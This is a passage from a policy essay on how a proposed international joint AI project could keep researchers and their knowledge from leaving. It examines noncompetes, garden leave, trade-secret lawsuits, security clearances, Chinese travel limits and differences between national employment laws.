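As a rough calculation, suppose a researcher is sure to make a discovery inside a joint project, which will publish it after ten years. At the discount rate used earlier, 0.1 a year, that credit is worth 37 percent of immediate credit. If she could make the same discovery outside without delay, with an 80 percent chance of success and full credit, leaving would be worth 80 percent. She should stay if her peers would give her only a fifth of the usual credit, which would reduce the value of leaving to 16 percent,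 or if a shortage of equipment cut her chance of success to 10 percent. A project can therefore keep her by making outside work difficult or disreputable, or by shortening its embargo.

### Could an AI researcher do what Venter did?

Training a frontier model is expensive, but so was sequencing the genome. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost nearly half a billion dollars. Celera's $300 million would be roughly $600 million in today's money. Investors have given larger sums to several founders who left AI companies. Money may become a greater obstacle if training costs rise as steeply as Abecassis and colleagues project.

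Chips would be harder to replace. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. MacAskill's proposed founding members include the Netherlands but not Taiwan, so they would need Taiwan's cooperation to control the supply. Suppliers can also create rivals, as Perkin-Elmer, which owned the maker of the DNA sequencing machines, did with Celera. A chip company or cloud provider that lost customers when the labs merged would have a similar motive to back a breakaway group. The members of a joint project would therefore have to restrict those suppliers as well as researchers.

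Ideas are much easier to move. A researcher who has learned why one training method works and another fails can take that knowledge with her, and it could save her next employer many expensive experiments. It would also weaken a limit on computing power. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given result to an eighth, a training run at MacAskill's limit of 10^27 operations could match one that would take 8 × 10^27 today. A departing researcher might therefore help an outside group approach the frontier without breaking the limit.

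A country outside the agreement could take in scientists who left the joint project and let them publish immediately. This would appeal most to researchers whose best results the project had kept secret. Someone who moved for that reason might not need a frontier training run, since a new method tested on a small model can earn a great deal of credit.

Whether she kept her colleagues' respect would depend on what they thought of the restraint. At present AI researchers often admire people who leave to start a rival lab. *Pacing the Frontier* was signed by people from the companies they want to be able to slow down, much as Berg's committee came from the field it asked to pause. But it asks only for a way to coordinate, and its signers have not agreed to shun anyone who carries on. Even a strong shared norm might not deter someone like He, who expected the world to honor him for breaking one.

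## Legal means of keeping researchers and their knowledge

The directors of a joint project could use the law to make leaving slower or less rewarding, though they could not stop their staff from wanting to leave. Some legal tools, such as contracts that delay a move to a competitor or rules that require permission to travel abroad, restrict researchers' movement. Trade-secret law and government secrecy let researchers leave but limit what they may use or publish afterward. Security clearance requirements control who may see the work. A researcher who wants credit usually needs to publish as well as move, so these tools affect her differently from a colleague who only wants a higher salary.

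### Noncompetes and garden leave

A noncompete bars a former employee from working for a competitor for a set time. A worker on garden leave is still employed and paid, but is given no work and may not start another job. British workers usually get no pay during a noncompete, according to The Irish Times' *The career costs of non-competes* (2026). Hedge funds in London often make portfolio managers wait 18 months to two years, and analysts a year.

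Employers say they need these delays because a promise of confidentiality protects them only partly. A researcher who has returned her laptop still remembers which experiments failed. After some months away, what she knows may be out of date.

Google DeepMind has used long noncompetes in Britain. Heise's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year* summarizes a Business Insider report based on interviews with former staff. Two of them said that six-month noncompetes were common, including among people who had worked on the Gemini models, and some senior researchers had to wait a year. DeepMind kept paying their salaries, and the length depended partly on how important the person was to the company. According to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025), Google replied that its contracts met market standards and that it used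 noncompetes selectively.

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the leading AI model changes about every seven weeks. At that rate, a researcher on six months' leave would miss three or four changes, and one on a year's leave would miss about seven. Some of what she knew would still be useful. The transformer is still in use years after Google published it, and a secret training method could also outlast several leading models.

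She may lose a discovery during the delay too. If a rival publishes at a rate of 0.5 a year, as in the earlier worked example, there is a 22 percent chance that the rival will publish her intended result during six months' leave. She may also find it harder to get hired. A former DeepMind employee told Business Insider that a year is "forever in AI" and asked who would want to sign somebody who could not start for that long.

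In March 2025 Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director and then a vice president at Microsoft AI, wrote that DeepMind staff contacted him every week "in despair" about their notice periods and noncompetes. He worked for a competitor, and some of them were also asking him for jobs. Still, someone who wanted only a steady income would be happy with a year's salary for no work. These researchers may have feared missing a discovery, but they may also have had much better-paid offers.

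### Where employers can enforce a delay

California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, has long refused to enforce noncompetes against employees. Two laws that took effect in January 2024 strengthened the ban by requiring employers to tell workers that their noncompetes were void and by giving workers the right to sue over them, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. The ban also covers contracts signed in other states or countries, which is why some DeepMind researchers have considered moving to California. A British employer might still sue them in a British court, which would matter to anyone who had property in London or planned to return.

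California's ban on noncompete agreements has an exception for people who sell a business, so a founder who sells a company can agree not to compete with the buyer. If governments created a joint project by buying the existing companies, they might be able to bind the founders and other major shareholders this way. This would probably not work for an ordinary engineer who held a few shares, because California courts have refused to enforce noncompete agreements when the sale of stock was a way around the ban.

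In April 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, adopted a nationwide rule against nearly all noncompetes. A federal judge in Texas set it aside that August, before it took effect, and the FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025, so state law still governs noncompetes. Florida moved in the opposite direction from California in 2025, after lobbying by the hedge fund Citadel, and now allows noncompetes of up to four years for many well-paid employees, long enough for the leading AI model to change about 30 times.

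English courts enforce a noncompete only if it goes no further than is reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate interest, such as confidential information. Goodwin Procter's *UK Non-Competes* (2026) adds that a delay before joining a competitor can be justified when an employee's sensitive knowledge is hard to separate from her general experience, as seems true of AI researchers. The law sets no maximum length, but the Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) says that courts are likely to accept more than 12 months only in exceptional cases.

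A noncompete can delay people even if a court would not enforce it, because most people never test their contracts in court. About five million employees in Great Britain have a noncompete, typically for around six months. In a YouGov survey, around half of respondents thought their employer would probably enforce one, and the losing side in court generally pays the winner's legal costs. Damien Couture, a trader whose former hedge fund sued him when he joined a rival, described "seven, eight months of hell", though he still thinks companies need noncompetes.

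In 2023 British ministers promised to limit non-compete clauses to three months, but they never introduced the limit. In February 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority recommended banning the clauses for workers paid below a certain salary and limiting their length for those paid more, according to Withers' *The Competition And Markets Authority Publishes Response On Reform Of Non-compete Clauses* (2026). Only the limit would be likely to help DeepMind's researchers, who presumably earn too much for the ban to cover them.

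Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised legislation to restrict noncompetes on October 9, 2026, after more than 20 technology founders wrote to him about the difficulty of hiring. The Budget later that month confirmed that the reform would cover the whole economy, but A&O Shearman's *Budget 2026* (2026) notes that it left open whether to use a ban, a time limit or a salary threshold. The government plans to give details in early 2027. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *PM Announces Plans To Restrict The Use Of Non-competes* (2026) adds that the government may also restrict notice periods, because employers could otherwise replace noncompetes with long garden leave.

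| Place | Can an employer enforce a noncompete? | Longest delay | Must the employer pay during it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No, except after the sale of a business | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Florida | Yes | Four years, for well-paid staff | No |
| Britain | Only if a court finds it reasonable | No fixed limit, but rarely over a year | No |
| Germany | Yes, if it pays compensation | Two years | Yes, at least half of previous pay |

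### What happened in Michigan and Hawaii

The effect of noncompetes is hard to measure by comparing people who signed them with people who did not, because companies tend to ask for them from the employees they most want to keep. Economists have instead looked for places where the law changed. Michigan had banned noncompetes since 1905, but in 1985 its legislature repealed the ban, apparently by accident, when it rewrote the state's antitrust law. Employers had not campaigned for the change, so it is a good natural experiment.

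In 2009, Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming published a study of the repeal. They used patents to follow inventors who worked in Michigan before 1985, and counted a job change when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different company. They compared these inventors with others in states that still did not enforce noncompetes. Job changes in Michigan fell by about 8 percent relative to the other states. The drop was larger for inventors who specialized in a narrow technical field, and for those whose skills were especially useful to their current employer.

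An eight percent effect would keep only eight of every 100 researchers who would otherwise leave a lab each year for other employers. The patent data miss people who changed jobs without patenting again, and many Michigan inventors may have had no noncompete, so the effect on those who did have one could be greater. The effect would also be larger for AI researchers because they are specialists. But a joint project could not rely on noncompetes to keep everyone who knew a crucial secret.

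Marx, Fleming and Jasjit Singh later found that the repeal had encouraged inventors to leave Michigan for states that did not enforce noncompetes. The effect was stronger among inventors who collaborated more and whose patents had more impact. Restricting movement between local employers seems to have pushed some of the best people out of the state. In a joint project, a researcher who could not easily move to another lab in a member country might similarly leave for a country outside the agreement.

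Hawaii made the opposite change in July 2015, when it banned new noncompetes for employees of technology businesses. Natarajan Balasubramanian and colleagues found that the ban increased job changes among technology workers by 11 percent and the pay of new hires by 4 percent. The same law banned clauses that stop people from recruiting their former colleagues, so the ban on noncompetes may not account for the whole effect. Hawaii's technology industry is also small and far from most other employers.

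The Department for Business and Trade cites a 2021 study that similarly found stricter enforcement of noncompetes lowered earnings by up to 4 percent, which would be up to $40,000 a year for a researcher earning $1 million. A joint project with a monopoly would have less need for noncompetes to hold down pay, since its staff would already have few other employers to turn to.

Noncompetes also seem to reduce the number of new companies. The FTC estimated that a national ban would add about 8,500 new businesses a year, a 2.7 percent increase. The economists Sampsa Samila and Olav Sorenson found that extra venture capital led to more new firms in states that restricted noncompetes than in states that enforced them. Even founders who are free to start a company may have to wait for experienced hires who are bound by noncompetes. Alan Chang, who founded the energy company Fuse, told The Irish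 Times that waiting six months for his chief technology officer had held the company back.

Most governments would see fewer startups as a reason to abolish noncompetes, but the founders of a joint project might welcome the effect, because a startup could become the rival they wanted to avoid. They might also get some of the benefits that employers claim. The department cites a 2019 study that linked average enforcement to 14 percent more training than no enforcement, though the evidence on whether noncompetes encourage innovation is mixed.

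### Trade secrets

An employer that cannot keep a researcher from joining a competitor can still try to stop her from taking its secrets with her. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a company sue anyone who improperly acquires, discloses or uses its trade secrets. The act allows competitors to discover the same thing independently, and it forbids courts from blocking someone from taking a new job merely because of what she knows.

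xAI relied on this act after eight of its engineers and executives left for OpenAI in the summer of 2025. It accused two of them, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, of taking source code and other confidential material, and accused OpenAI of encouraging the thefts. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but let xAI revise it. As an article on Mondaq explains, xAI had described what the employees did before they joined OpenAI, but not what OpenAI had done.

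By the time Lin dismissed the case for good in June, it concerned a single presentation, in which xAI claimed Li had revealed training techniques for its Grok 4 model while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin found that xAI had not given enough reason to think OpenAI knew it was hearing trade secrets, since a slide marked "confidential" could have had an innocent explanation. Lin also found that even if Li had revealed secrets, OpenAI had only received them, and the law required it to have actively acquired, disclosed or used them. OpenAI then asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal costs.

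xAI might have done better in a state that accepts the theory of inevitable disclosure. Under this theory, an employer can argue that someone's new job is so similar to the old one that she is bound to use its secrets, even if she tries not to. A California appeals court rejected the theory in 2002 in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock*. It reasoned that an employer could otherwise block a job change without any noncompete, which would defeat the state's ban.

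AI companies have particular trouble proving that a competitor used a secret. If a rival suddenly calls all of a company's customers, the company can infer that somebody probably took its customer list. But an outsider can rarely tell from a finished model how the developer trained it. A researcher may also help her new employer by advising against an experiment she knows will fail, and then there is no stolen file to use as evidence.

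Publishing a trade secret is much riskier than using it quietly, because a paper carries the author's name and a date. Trade-secret law may therefore restrain people who want public credit more effectively than it restrains people who want money. A researcher who wanted both could tell her new colleagues what she knew and earn internal credit for it without publishing.

Individuals may have more to fear from these lawsuits than companies do. Early in its separate case against Li, xAI obtained a temporary order that kept him from working at OpenAI until xAI confirmed he no longer had its confidential material. OpenAI withdrew his job offer. This later weakened xAI's case against OpenAI, because Li had never worked there and could not have used the secrets.

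Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 over hardware secrets, and its complaint contains much of what xAI's lacked. Apple accuses Chang Liu, a former Apple engineer, of using a security flaw to download confidential files from its network while he worked for OpenAI. It also accuses Tang Tan, OpenAI's hardware chief, of asking job candidates to bring Apple parts to interviews for "show and tell". Apple says Tan and his colleagues circulated an internal Apple document on security checks for departing employees, and offers this as evidence that they knew about the employees' obligations. It also alleges that OpenAI got a supplier to use Apple's metal-finishing technique.

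OpenAI denies wrongdoing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple* reports that at a hearing on October 14 Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to issue an order against the company. OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed information while the case continues, and to copy the contents of 14 employees' devices for examination. It has also accused a former employee who returned to Apple of sending more than 100 confidential OpenAI files to personal accounts.

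The agreement limits OpenAI's use of the information, but it does not require anyone to return to Apple. Roughly 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal of Apple Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026). OpenAI argues that Apple is using the lawsuit to discourage more employees from leaving. Even a weak case could deter them, because few engineers want a court to search their phones.

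### Classification and prepublication review

Governments can restrict information more strictly than companies can. The United States classifies information if its release could damage national security, and anyone who discloses it can go to prison. Classification generally applies only to information that the government owns, controls or pays for. The work of a government-run AI project could therefore be classified, but a company's private research does not become classified just because an official finds it dangerous.

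Nuclear weapons are an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act treats information on how to design them as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government used the act to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together mostly from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. Congress would have to pass a new law to treat AI research the same way, and the courts might find that the law violates free speech.

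Under American rules from 2009, officials who classify information normally set a date for its release within ten years but can extend it to 25. At the discount rate of 0.1 a year used earlier, credit delayed by 25 years is worth about 8 percent as much as immediate credit. The prospect of credit after that long would give a researcher little reason to stay in a joint project.

Invention secrecy orders harmed small firms after the Second World War, and more than 5,000 are in force today. Officials usually renew them a year at a time. But the orders apply only to patent applications, and AI companies often keep their training methods secret instead of patenting them. If a researcher posted a method online without applying for a patent, the patent office would never review it.

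Prepublication review continues after a person leaves. Former officers of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) must submit books and articles about their work to the agency before showing them to a publisher. In 1977 Frank Snepp, a former officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without doing so. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let it take all of his earnings from the book because he had broken his agreement. Snepp was still publicly known as the author. A similar financial penalty in a joint project would do little to deter somebody who published for recognition, unless the paper was also withdrawn or the person could go to prison.

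Reviewers have their own reasons for caution, since an official may lose her job for approving a harmful paper but may face no consequences for delaying a harmless one. A joint project could give authors a decision by a set deadline and let them appeal to scientists outside the project. This would make a promise of credit easier to believe without letting authors decide for themselves what was safe.

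### What a clearance can do

A security clearance is official permission to see classified information, usually after a background check. A cleared person also needs a reason to see each document. Directors can use clearances to keep secrets from people they distrust, and an American employee has few ways to challenge a refusal. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that nobody has a right to a clearance and that an appeals board could not review the government's reasons for denying one.

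The government can't use a security clearance to make someone stay. Even a scientist with the highest clearance may resign at any time, as long as she keeps what she has learned secret. Withdrawing a clearance forces people out of the work. After his 1954 security hearing, Oppenheimer lost access to atomic secrets, but he continued to run the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and could publish anything that wasn't secret.

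Clearances could also exclude people the project wanted. The United States grants them only to its citizens, with limited exceptions. In 2022 about 38 percent of leading AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, according to the think tank MacroPolo. Some have since become citizens, but a joint project with strict rules would have to turn away many of the rest. Those turned away could take their general knowledge to an outside lab, and they would not be leaving to gain credit or money.

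### Chinese travel limits

China restrains AI researchers more directly. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that the government had begun requiring some leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before traveling abroad. Officials chose founders, researchers and executives for their importance to the country, not just their rank, according to the report, which The Straits Times republished as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. China had long applied such limits to nuclear scientists and executives of state companies. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources and could not tell how many people the new limits covered.

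By September the government had extended the travel curbs to some families. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), another Bloomberg report, says some spouses and children now need approval even for short trips. Someone whose family must stay at home has a strong reason to come back. On September 15 China also introduced formal rules that let it ban people from leaving if it believes they endanger the country's industrial or technological security, as AFP reported in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

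These limits should keep people in the country more reliably than a noncompete, but they may make others leave before the limits apply to them. Bloomberg suggests that ambitious engineers may have to choose earlier in their careers between staying and going abroad. A Chinese student in California who expects to need permission for every conference may decide not to go home. It is too early to say how many people have left or stayed away for this reason, and counting those who stayed in the country would not show how many had wanted to leave.

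Democratic governments would find it harder to copy China. In 1958 the US Supreme Court treated freedom to travel as part of the liberty that the Constitution protects, and ruled that the State Department could not refuse passports because of people's political beliefs. But in 1981 the Court let the government revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing American agents abroad. A government in a joint project might therefore be able to stop one dangerous individual from traveling, but it would have much more trouble defending in court a travel ban on thousands of researchers who had done nothing wrong.

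### A project without a single employment law

MacAskill's proposed treaty has nine founding members, and each has its own rules on noncompetes. If the project hired researchers in San Francisco, London and Berlin with the same one-year noncompete, the Californian could ignore it, the Londoner might have to go to court to escape it, and the Berliner could demand compensation. Writing Florida law into all three contracts would probably not help, because California limits employers' use of other states' law and European courts generally give employees the protections of the country where they usually work.

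The project could instead be an international organization with its own staff rules. CERN works this way, and its employees take disputes to a tribunal in Geneva rather than to Swiss or French courts. But such a tribunal deals mainly with what the organization owes its staff, and it could not order an AI company in another country to dismiss someone. MacAskill also wants private companies to do the development, so most researchers would probably work for a contractor under national law.

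Secrecy rules would also divide the staff. American export-control law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague as an export to that colleague's country, even if both are in California. The members could agree on exemptions and recognize each other's clearances. Without that, a Japanese researcher might be unable to read an American teammate's results, and neither could fairly judge how much credit the other deserved.

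Members could get around some of these differences by passing the same law in each country. One model is a 2022 US law that bars people who have held certain intelligence posts from working for the governments of China, Russia and several other countries, and makes them wait 30 months before working for other foreign governments. A similar law for the joint project could forbid former staff to do frontier AI work outside the membership. Congress could write the US version to override California's ban on noncompetes.

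It would be harder to enforce once someone had left. France, Switzerland and Singapore are not among MacAskill's founding members, and a German researcher can move to Paris as easily as to Munich. Countries rarely extradite people for breaking an employment contract. They may extradite someone for stealing trade secrets if that is also a crime under their own law, but a government that had recruited the researcher would have little reason to cooperate. The project could threaten to take away her pension or her right to return, but this would do little to deter someone who expected to become famous abroad.

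Paying people to wait would be simpler. If 100 of 1,000 researchers left each year, and each received $1 million for a year of garden leave, the project would pay $100 million a year, or about 1.5 percent of the $6.6 billion that Abecassis and colleagues project for a single training run. Researchers who want credit would still lose a year in which others might beat them to a result. The project could offer to publish their harmless work sooner if they waited. It would give up little by doing so, and an outside employer could not make the same offer because the project would own the work. But a researcher whose best discovery was too dangerous to publish could get nothing from this offer, and she might be the one the directors most wanted to keep.
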